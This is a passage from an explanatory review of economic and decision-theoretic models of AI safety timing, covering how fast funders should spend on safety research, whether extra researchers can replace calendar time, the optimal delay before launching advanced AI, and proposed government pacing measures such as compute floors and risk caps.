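Here γ is the weight on research and ρ says how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at very low values the scarcer one determines the result. The probability that AGI goes well is an S-curve in preparedness, with steepness l and midpoint S0:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S0))).

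The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the quantity to maximise is an average over arrival dates, U = ∫ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−dt) dt, where p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t. The discount rate d, set at 2 percent a year, covers other disasters and anything else that could make the work useless before AGI arrives.

Cook and Corlouer use three forecasts, with a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030, 2040 or 2050. They also use three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard one, and further preparation raises the odds most slowly in the hard case. The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as shares of capital per year, are roughly these:

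| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Some figures are ranges because the paper gives slightly different numbers for the hard cases in different places. It concludes that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent, when actual spending was at most 3 percent.

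A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far away. Because the S-curve starts flat, a funder with decades left does better to let the capital grow until it can pay for enough research to reach the steep part, but a funder who expects AGI by 2030 may never get to use the savings.

The same equations show how much the arrival date matters. Suppose research is the only stock, it loses no relevance, and spending is steady at $100 million a year. With spending measured in millions of dollars, as in their calculations, the stock grows by 100^0.3, or about 4 units, each year. In the medium case, the chance of success rises from 10 percent today to 27 percent if AGI arrives in three years and 73 percent if it arrives in eight, so the five extra years add 46 percentage points. They add 21 points in the easy case, because success is already likely after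 three years, and only 10 in the hard case. The levels depend on a steepness that was a guess for the full model, but with other values five extra years would still matter most when the problem is neither nearly solved nor very far from solved.

Cook and Corlouer also consider a "fire alarm", a late signal to funders that AGI is a known, short time away. Being able to spend 10 percent of capital in the final six months raises U by 36 percent, and being able to spend 20 percent in the final year raises it by 56 percent. The possibility of a fire alarm also makes it better to spend faster beforehand, which surprised them. Their main results assume no such warning.

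The individual numbers are not very reliable. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The starting capital of $4 billion was a share of an estimated $32 billion in effective altruist wealth, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after publication. To see how much the guesses mattered, Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best constant spending rate was then 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best simple schedule was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These results still support spending more than 3 percent a year, but the 35 percent figure depends on a particular set of assumptions.

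The economist Phil Trammell, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, thought the approach broadly right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will respond, and Trammell's own simple game-theoretic model of that problem had led him to different conclusions. He also found errors that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. One is that the unit of money can change whether spending produces more research before or after the late warning. With the research exponents of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, $400 million produces 6.0 units of research before and 1.3 after if the calculation is in millions, but 0.76 before and 0.96 after if it is in billions.

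The reply was that this error didn't affect the main results, since they included no spending after a warning and measured spending in millions of dollars throughout. A future version would keep one exponent and multiply the returns after the warning by a constant. On the single funder, the reply was that funders of work on AI risk share a goal, and that their work probably doesn't change how much safety work AI companies do. The second assumption matters for any model of preparation time, because if companies respond to outside safety work by doing less of their own, that offsets part of the stock's growth.

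In a follow-up, Cook asked how much a funder gains from knowing the arrival date better, comparing a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. In his summary, a funder who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast, then learned the truth and changed the spending schedule, would increase U by about 40 percent after wrongly expecting a late arrival and about 20 percent after wrongly expecting an early one. His worked example for medium difficulty reverses the order, with gains of 20 percent for the funder who expected a late arrival and 35 percent for the one who expected an early arrival. In either case, changing one's confidence in a forecast by less than ten percentage points is worth little or nothing.

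### Dickens's threshold model

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model to test the intuition that donors should spend faster if AGI will arrive sooner. In the model, donors must pay for an unknown amount of research before AGI arrives. If they pay for enough, all goes well, and otherwise everyone dies. Both the required amount and the arrival date follow log-normal distributions, which allow for estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten. Each decade, donors choose how much of their money to spend and invest the rest. If they survive, they benefit from the money they have left.

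If the median arrival date for AGI is ten years away, the best plan is for donors to spend 5 percent of their capital a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2 percent a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is 2050, optimal spending peaks at 3 percent a year. If the median is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

Dickens and Cook agree about the direction but not about the amounts. If AGI is near, Dickens's 5 percent is far below the 25 to 35 percent in Cook and Corlouer's table. Much of the gap may come from different assumptions about what money is worth after AGI. Cook and Corlouer give leftover capital no value. Dickens did the same in an earlier draft, where the best plan was to spend much more each decade, and in some conditions the entire budget. Different assumptions about whether money will still be useful after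 AGI can therefore lead to different conclusions about how urgent safety research is.

### Early and late labour

Researchers can't save their time for later as they can save money. In 2014, Ord asked which kinds of work people should do early and which late. His nearsightedness argument favours doing specific research late, whereas recruiting, training and choosing a direction benefit from an early start. Recruiting can grow exponentially for a while, and he thought an hour of movement building might well produce a hundred hours of work later.

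He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on building capacity and choosing research directions, and leave most specific research to later decades. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or persuades academics to take it seriously. At the time, experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050.

Extending the threshold model to labour gives an extreme version of this advice. Dickens supposed that the field has 1 percent of the labour it needs, that capacity-building grows it by 20 percent a year and that the median arrival date for AGI is 2050. The best plan is then to do no direct research until 2050. Since 2050 is the median, AGI has an even chance of arriving before that research begins. The plan makes sense only because the threshold is so far away that early research would almost certainly fall short of it. Dickens doubted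 that he had modelled labour correctly. Cook and Corlouer reach milder conclusions in a second model, where a community either builds its capacity or uses up some of it on direct work. The community should initially use at most about 3 percent of its capacity a year if the median is 2040 or 2050, and between 5 and 10 percent if the median is 2030.

Logarithmic returns give a reason to do more direct work early. In the example with a difficulty between 1 and 1,000 and one unit of work a year, an extra unit adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance of success if AI arrives in year 5, but only 0.36 if it arrives in year 40, because much more work has been done by then. Someone choosing which arrival date to prepare for should therefore choose the early one unless it is less than about one-seventh as likely as the late one.

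Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. The value of work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, relative to work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, is

(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon).

The p terms are the probabilities of the two cases, the n terms measure how relevant today's work would be, and the r terms are the total resources that each problem will have received by the time AI arrives. His colleagues' median estimates of the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which make work on early arrival about three times as valuable as work on later arrival. In a second version, extra work today leads to proportionally more work later. The result then depends on how much work each problem has already had, and work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case.

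Multiplying his colleagues' lowest estimates for the first version gives 0.12 and multiplying their highest gives 153, so he was right to conclude only that neither kind of work is clearly better by several orders of magnitude. He also counted any date up to 2035 as "soon". That case was unlikely in 2015, but it now includes the AI Futures Project's median forecasts, and the factor of 0.22 that reduced the value of preparing for it no longer applies.

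Ord accepted the hedging argument in a note added to his essay and returned to the question in 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median date for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned was 2038, with an 80 percent interval from three to a hundred years away. He thought there was about a one in five chance of it arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to have an effect, such as writing a book, keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. He thought governments and academics should hedge more against early arrival, but people who already work on AI risk might be neglecting slow projects. He added that direct work counts for more now because fewer people are doing it than will be later.

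Even if advanced AI arrives late, the accumulated stock of safety research and resources may not be useful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a world where AI research becomes fully automated only in 2045. The safety community would have had 20 more years to gather resources and improve its understanding, but it might lack good ways to spend its money if the field were crowded or the leading developers were in China.

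### Whether more researchers can replace years

The harm from AI arriving early depends on whether a larger research effort can make up for the lost time. In Cotton-Barratt's model it can do so fully, because only the total amount of work matters, so ten people working for one year achieve as much as one person working for ten. Cook and Corlouer apply diminishing returns to each year's spending, so the same money buys more research when it is spread over more years. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that part of the growth in safety knowledge rises with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety.

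These assumptions imply very different amounts of extra effort to make up for having less time. If a year of effort x produces x^η of research and all of it stays relevant, then producing as much research as doubling the number of years would requires multiplying the yearly effort by 2^(1/η).

| Returns to a year's effort | Yearly effort needed to match twice the years |
|---|---|
| Proportional (η = 1) | 2 times as much |
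| Square root (η = 0.5) | 4 times as much |
| Cook and Corlouer's value for research (η = 0.3) | 10 times as much |
| Work that people must do in sequence | No amount is enough |

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares argues for something close to the last row. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years in sequence. Forty researchers could finish in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, and 4,000 researchers would need just as long. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if the field gets all 900 person-years of the divisible work in exchange.

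Soares compares the sequential part to general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of rethinking the basic concepts. He adds that a field sometimes has to train a new generation on flawed ideas before anyone can see past them. He expects theoretical work on alignment to be like this, whereas many people can work in parallel on observing how current models behave. He also suspects that skilled newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research directions, so a team four times as large wouldn't finish in a quarter of the time.

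One commenter objected that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, and that wartime engineering shows how much a large effort can speed up progress. Soares's side replied that engineers can help in large numbers only once somebody has worked out what to build, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage. More researchers can also try a wider variety of ideas. If a few ideas are worth far more than all the others, a hundred people trying different directions are much more likely to find one than ten people are, though each of them may still need several years to find out whether an idea works.

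Another commenter estimated the value of time at roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of the future for each doubling of the period from when people understand the basic shape of what will become AGI to when it is strongly superintelligent. This relationship is also logarithmic, but its slope is at most a tenth of that in the example above. Someone else replied that the period was probably negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood it.

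In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) puts the dispute in a general form that covers research as a whole and AI research in particular. Two things can limit effective research, and the scarcer one does. One is the supply of researchers and equipment, and the other is the "parallelization technology" that lets them work on different things at once and combine the results. Adding researchers helps until there are more than this technology can support, after which they mostly duplicate each other's work. Experiments are also partly sequential, because many computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments but don't make any single one shorter.

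This limit will matter more if AI systems do much of the safety research, because the number of researchers could then grow very quickly. Copies of a model can share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects a large but limited one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. AI may also help with some kinds of research more than others. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people will find it harder to evaluate AI's conceptual research than its empirical research, and Soares considers conceptual research the most sequential kind.

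Trammell says the limit has barely been studied, but he thinks researchers could measure it. They could give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and record how far each team gets in a fixed time. The point at which extra agents stop helping would show how much calendar time a larger workforce can replace for that task. To measure the limit for safety research, they would have to repeat the experiment with problems that are much harder to score.

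## Adding the cost of waiting

While an AI launch is delayed, people die, other disasters can happen, and everyone goes without whatever good the AI would do. Without these losses, anyone who thought that preparation lowers AI risk would want to wait until the risk stopped falling. A few economists and philosophers have weighed the losses against a falling risk curve and solved for the best launch date. Their formulas can give anything from an immediate launch to a wait of 170 years for the same starting risk of 50 percent, mostly because they count different losses.

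### Binder's rule

The decision-maker in Binder's model wants only for humanity to survive and realise its potential. Until the launch, the background risk of extinction is λ per year. A launch in year t destroys humanity with probability p(t) and otherwise ends all danger.

If S(t) is the chance that humanity is still alive in year t, the overall chance of success is

V(t) = S(t)·(1 − p(t)).

A slightly longer wait makes S a little smaller and 1 − p a little larger. V keeps rising as long as

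−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) > λ,

where p′ is the slope of the risk curve, a negative number. The left side is the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch, so the rule is to wait while that gain exceeds the background extinction rate. For example, if a launch would go well with 80 percent probability this year and 81 percent next year, the gain is 1.25 percent. Waiting is right if the background rate is lower than that. Like any year-by-year comparison, the rule can mislead on an S-curve or a threshold.

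If the launch risk declines exponentially at rate r, the left side becomes r·p/(1 − p), and the two sides are equal when

p* = λ / (λ + r).

Here p* is the highest launch risk worth accepting. In Binder's example, the background rate is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, which puts p* at about 1 percent. A launch risk that starts at 50 percent takes about 38 years to fall to that level. If the risk fell by only 3 percent a year, p* would be 3.2 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily a gamble of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

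Because a constant background risk eventually kills everyone, launching is always right at some point in this model, however dangerous the AI remains. The background risk also limits how long it makes sense to wait. With a starting AI risk of 50 percent and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, waiting more than 693 years is worse than launching immediately, because humanity's chance of surviving the wait falls below 50 percent.

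Binder also points out that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that thinks war has a 1 percent chance each year of destroying it would use that figure for λ and accept a launch risk of almost 9 percent. Publishing a new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 12 to 8 percent could then do harm, because the government would launch immediately, while the risk was still eight times too high for humanity as a whole. Without the technique, the government would have launched about three years later anyway, when the risk on the same exponential curve had fallen to almost 9 percent. The technique does harm only if those three years would have changed something, for example by giving other countries time to negotiate a longer wait.

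### Bostrom's optimal delay

Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most years of life. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − p)·1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any catastrophe risk p below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

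When people can also choose to launch later, the expected years of life for a launch in year t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)·(1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1.

Here m0 is today's death rate (1/40, or 2.5 percent, a year), m1 is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year), and p0 is the risk of catastrophe from launching today. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

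Setting the slope of E to zero gives the highest launch risk worth accepting,

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

and the best delay is the time the risk takes to fall from p0 to that level:

t* = (1/r)·ln[p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now. The table compares this with Binder's rule for a starting risk of 50 percent, using his background rate of 0.1 percent.

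| Yearly fall in launch risk | Acceptable risk, Bostrom | Wait, Bostrom | Acceptable risk, Binder | Wait, Binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 9.0% | 170 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 0.14% | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 0.04% | 3.1 years |

In Bostrom's model, both slow and fast progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, a year of waiting lowers it from 50 to 49.5 percent. In that year 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch. These deaths lower an average person's chance of living to benefit by 1.25 percentage points, while the reduced risk raises it by only half a point. At 10 percent a year, the gain is 5 points and waiting is clearly better. At 50 percent a year, waiting is better still at first, but after four years the risk is so low that another year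 would remove less than 2 points, while more than 2 percent of people would die.

The longest wait therefore comes from fairly slow progress. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year. If the risk falls by less than about 2.3 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once. Long delays are best only if the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of 31.4 years. Bostrom's table lists 14.3, apparently a misprint.

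### Whose deaths count

The two rules are almost the same formula. If nobody died after a successful launch, m1 would be zero and Bostrom's acceptable risk would be m0/(m0 + r), which is Binder's formula with m0 in place of λ. Setting m1 to zero raises the acceptable risk only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent when progress is 10 percent a year. Bostrom's model accepts a risk of about 19 percent and Binder's about 1 percent because the background rate is 25 times higher in Bostrom's.

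Binder counts only human extinction as a loss, so in his model nothing is lost when one person dies of heart disease and another is born. Bostrom counts every death among people now alive and gives no weight to anyone born later. Binder's 38-year wait carries a 3.7 percent chance of human extinction from a cause other than AI. At Bostrom's death rate, about 61 percent of the people alive today would also die during that wait.

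A person might give equal weight to humanity's survival and to the survival of an average living person. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, that person's best choice is to wait about 16 years and launch when the risk is about 9 percent. Disagreements over the right launch date may therefore have little to do with AI, since two people who agree on every fact about safety research can favor dates decades apart if one of them cares mainly about future generations.

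The best launch date also differs from person to person. For the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want a launch in about four months, when the risk is 48 percent. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13 percent. Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or unhappy have less to lose. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch than one that weights everyone equally.

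His other refinements change the best delay most when progress is slow. The table shows the best delays for a starting risk of 50 percent as he adds assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after AGI also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
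| Moderate risk aversion as well | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting gives little weight to distant centuries, so a successful launch is worth less and people have less reason to hurry. If life is better after AGI, the launch becomes more valuable again, and discounting then makes people more impatient because they would rather have the better life soon. Risk aversion reflects most people's unwillingness to accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them. Across all four rows, the delay ranges from 0 to 29 years in the column for the slowest safety progress but only from 3.2 to 3.9 years in the column for the fastest, so these choices matter little to anyone who expects rapid progress.

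### A short pause once AGI exists

Bostrom expects safety progress to be rapid for little more than a year once AGI exists, then return to roughly its earlier rate for several years and eventually become very slow. In most of the eight scenarios in his multiphase model, the best plan is to pause for a few months or a few years after AGI exists and then launch.

His formula for the acceptable risk explains why the pause is short. In the earlier example, the launch risk is 41 percent when AGI arrives and falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for four months. Suppose the rate then drops to 30 percent for a year, and to 2 percent after that. The acceptable risk is 2 percent during the first four months and 6 percent during the following year, so waiting is right throughout. By the end of those 16 months, the launch risk has fallen to 19 percent. Research progress then slows to 2 percent a year,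 which raises the acceptable risk to 54 percent, so launching becomes the better choice even though it still has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

The same reasoning favours reaching AGI sooner. If the risk falls by only 2 percent a year before AGI exists, waiting through those years loses more lives than it saves, while waiting for some months afterwards is worthwhile. When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose the speed of development, the best launch date is often earlier than the default. In one case, it is 1.3 years from the start instead of five. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan's takeoff model gives more reason to pause early.

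Background deaths may not stay constant either. Bostrom thinks systems close to AGI are more likely to raise the death rate at first than to lower it. They could spread the ability to make biological weapons or provoke a major war, whereas new medicines take years to pass clinical trials. Doubling the death rate modestly shortens the best pause. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on AGI would lengthen it. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could expect about as many deaths during a 50-year wait as during a ten-year wait now.

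In a further version, Bostrom makes the system's danger unknown to the decision-maker and adds safety tests. When AGI arrives, its launch risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, so the initial estimate is the average, 50 percent. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If we ignore the improvement between tests, passing one test lowers the estimate to about 20 percent, and passing a second lowers it to 12 percent. The tests expose very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, since systems with those risks pass 90 and 80 percent of the time.

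If a system can be tested before launch, the best plan is to launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than set a date in advance. This policy raises expected welfare in all of Bostrom's scenarios, in some by allowing an earlier launch and in others by making the launch safer. It helps only if the people in charge will delay a launch when a test fails.

Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on his numbers, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. No one can just choose a launch date, and an attempt to pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and discredit later ones. It could move the work to less careful developers or into military programmes. Computing power could build up during a pause and make progress more sudden afterwards, or a temporary pause could become permanent. He thinks the least troublesome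 kind of pause is a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than the 16-month pause in the example above.

### Objections to counting only existing people

Bostrom examines what follows if only existing people count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He originally planned to cover the view that future generations matter too, but left it for later work that he says may never get done. In a 2003 paper, he showed that if future people count, even a very long delay that lowers existential risk can be worthwhile.

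Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this omission is too large to excuse. Even if Bostrom was only working out what one moral view implies, he chose to publish that analysis first, at a time when policymakers might act on it. Haggstrom also argues that most people would not accept a large chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, so the model leaves out their real preferences. Finally, he thinks developers would need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble, and Bostrom never mentions consent.

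The model can partly account for the objection about preferences. Stronger risk aversion lowers the acceptable risk, and the model can give some weight to concern for one's descendants, as in the example with equal weights. But no value of m0 or r can represent consent, because consent limits what anyone may do, whatever the expected benefits.

The formula also gives the same result for a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Most people would presumably refuse to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Someone who refuses to do that but accepts a 97 percent risk of killing everyone must care about something besides each person's chance of survival.

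Philosophers also dispute the person-affecting view itself. *It's Good to Create Happy People* rejects it and notes that the future could contain 10^52 people or more. If their lives count at all, the deaths during a wait of a few decades are a tiny loss compared with extinction. According to *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, philosophers have long considered the most serious objection to be that such views seem to permit creating a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. Some philosophers now accept that conclusion, while others have developed versions of the view that avoid it. The problem applies to AI because the launch date affects who will be born. A launch that left later generations with barely good lives would not have made those people worse off if they would never have existed otherwise.

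### Growth and longer lives

For an economist, the cost of waiting also includes the wealth that AI could create. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working paper behind his 2024 model, works out how long a planner should run a risky AI that boosts growth. The planner should stop when

v(c) = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate with AI, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

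How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of life then rises slowly, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and the planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ is only 5, which is already below 6, and the planner shouldn't use the AI at all.

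In a second model, the planner chooses between launching the AI now, at a one-time risk, and never launching it. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, growth is 2 percent and people live 100 years on average. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
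| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already well off have little to gain from it. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change how likely people are to be alive. Extra years of life also account for nearly all the benefit of a launch in Bostrom's results. Someone who doubts that AI would extend lives therefore has much less reason to hurry, unless they think wellbeing can grow without limit. Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their planner would give up a lot to reduce extinction risk and might not develop the AI at all if some risk remained, unless wellbeing had no upper limit.

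Jones also finds that caring more about the distant future doesn't always mean taking less risk. If AI only makes people richer, a lower discount rate makes the planner more cautious. If it also lengthens every future life, the highest acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because all later generations benefit. That figure assumes the only alternative is never to launch. A planner who could halve the risk by waiting ten years would lose only ten years of longer lives out of an enormous future. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply after that.

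Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds two things that Jones left out, ordinary growth without AI and a pause that makes the AI safer. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI, stopping the AI sacrifices less growth, and with γ close to 1 the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. Pausing to make the AI safer delays faster growth, and the discount rate determines how much that delay matters to the planner. Houlden notes that a 1 percent discount rate has the same effect as a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other causes, so the discount rate plays the same role as Binder's λ.

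In one calculation, AI brings 30 percent growth, and a six-month pause lowers its yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent. When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10 percent for each year of waiting, the results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which lowered the yearly risk to 0.6 and 0.27 percent. He later found that his program had sometimes missed the best solution. Corrected code showed that pausing was optimal in more cases, so the original table makes pausing look less attractive than it is in his model. He also assumes that a pause alone makes AI safer, although he says that in reality it would have to come with investment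 in safety.

### When speed lowers the total risk

In all these models, a world without advanced AI is either safe or only slightly dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead model a world that already has dangerous technology, so faster progress can make it safer. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so moving twice as fast halves the time spent at each level and therefore the hazard accumulated there. Stopping is the worst choice, because a world that stays forever at a dangerous level will eventually have a catastrophe.

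A more detailed version explains why the hazard rate might eventually fall. Governments can make technology safer by giving up some consumption. Poor societies need that consumption more than they need the extra safety, so the hazard rate at first rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they value their lives more, so they spend more on safety and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1. Faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

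The effect is small in the worked example, where the hazard rate is now 0.1 percent a year and still rising, and the long-run chance of survival is about 65 percent. A sudden jump to the technology of ten years from now would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten dangerous years.

This result assumes that safety improves with technology and wealth rather than with time alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if safety measures instead improve at a fixed pace, and more advanced technology is always more dangerous, then speeding up technology can turn a reasonable chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Binder and Bostrom's models are closer to this second case, since each calendar year of safety work lowers the launch risk.

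An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose technology passes through a dangerous stage that begins 20 years from now and lasts 20 years. Without safety work, the hazard rate during that stage is 1 percent a year. If technology moves twice as fast, the stage begins after 10 years and lasts 10. Starting now, safety work reduces the hazard rate by a fixed share each calendar year, compounded continuously.

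| Yearly reduction from safety work | Chance of catastrophe at normal speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Without independent safety work, doubling the speed almost halves the risk. If such work brings a 10 percent yearly reduction, doubling the speed doubles the risk, and at 5 percent the speed hardly matters. Bostrom's burst of safety progress after AGI falls between assuming no independent work and assuming a steady yearly reduction, because the most productive research can begin only when technology reaches a certain level but still takes calendar time to finish.

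Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model step risk. If doubling the speed of progress multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ, it multiplies total risk by 2^(ζ − 1), a rise of about 41 percent when ζ is 1.5. But if governments respond optimally and already spend money on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifices of consumption. With the values of β and γ from their worked example, the limit is 5. They warn that their equation exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many risky experiments at once. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

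Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy is optimal, and say that a bad enough policy failure could reverse their result. The result also requires balanced acceleration, in which protective technologies arrive sooner along with dangerous ones. According to the abstract of their 2025 revision, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That finding is about technology in general, and does not cover a policy that brought AI forward by ten years while vaccines, safety research and government budgets stayed on their old schedule.

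## Modelling the last months before superhuman AI

In Binder's and Bostrom's models, the danger comes from a single launch, and preparation lowers it over years. During the takeoff period, which begins with the Automated Coder, however, AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The danger can therefore grow many times over within weeks, and a month of delay helps much more at some points than at others.

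In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models the last months before superhuman AI month by month for an AI company and the government that regulates it. The government wants to promise that the danger will never exceed a set level and that development will never fall so far behind schedule that a foreign rival takes the lead. Gan asks whether the government can keep both promises when nobody knows how much safety research achieves.

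### The pacing proposals and their worked example

Gan took both promises and the most important numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published on 5 August 2026. It describes four ways the US government could slow the leading companies.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could enforce one by requiring companies to use all their computing power for outside customers, which would leave none for training better models. Compute floors, a less drastic option, would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. Companies would also have to publish the code and results of that research, because outsiders can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company has little reason to pass off capability research as safety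 research if its competitors can use the results. The government could also restrict which models companies use to automate AI research, for example by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

The AI Futures Project thinks a cap on risk would be best, if the government could run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company will create in the coming period, and the government would hold every company below a limit such as 1 percent a month. To continue, a company would need a good safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that its plans stay within the limit. The project admits that the limit is enormous by ordinary standards; American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

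The project's worked example, which has an 18-month takeoff, assumes that the safety-case regime would reduce the risk of AI takeover from 75 to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. It gives the takeoff and risk figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

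### How capability, knowledge and danger grow

The company in Gan's model has computing power K, which grows at a constant rate. It gives a share i to customers, x to capability research and s to safety research. Capability F rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of takeoff, at the speed

F′ = φ(F)·(xK)^ε.

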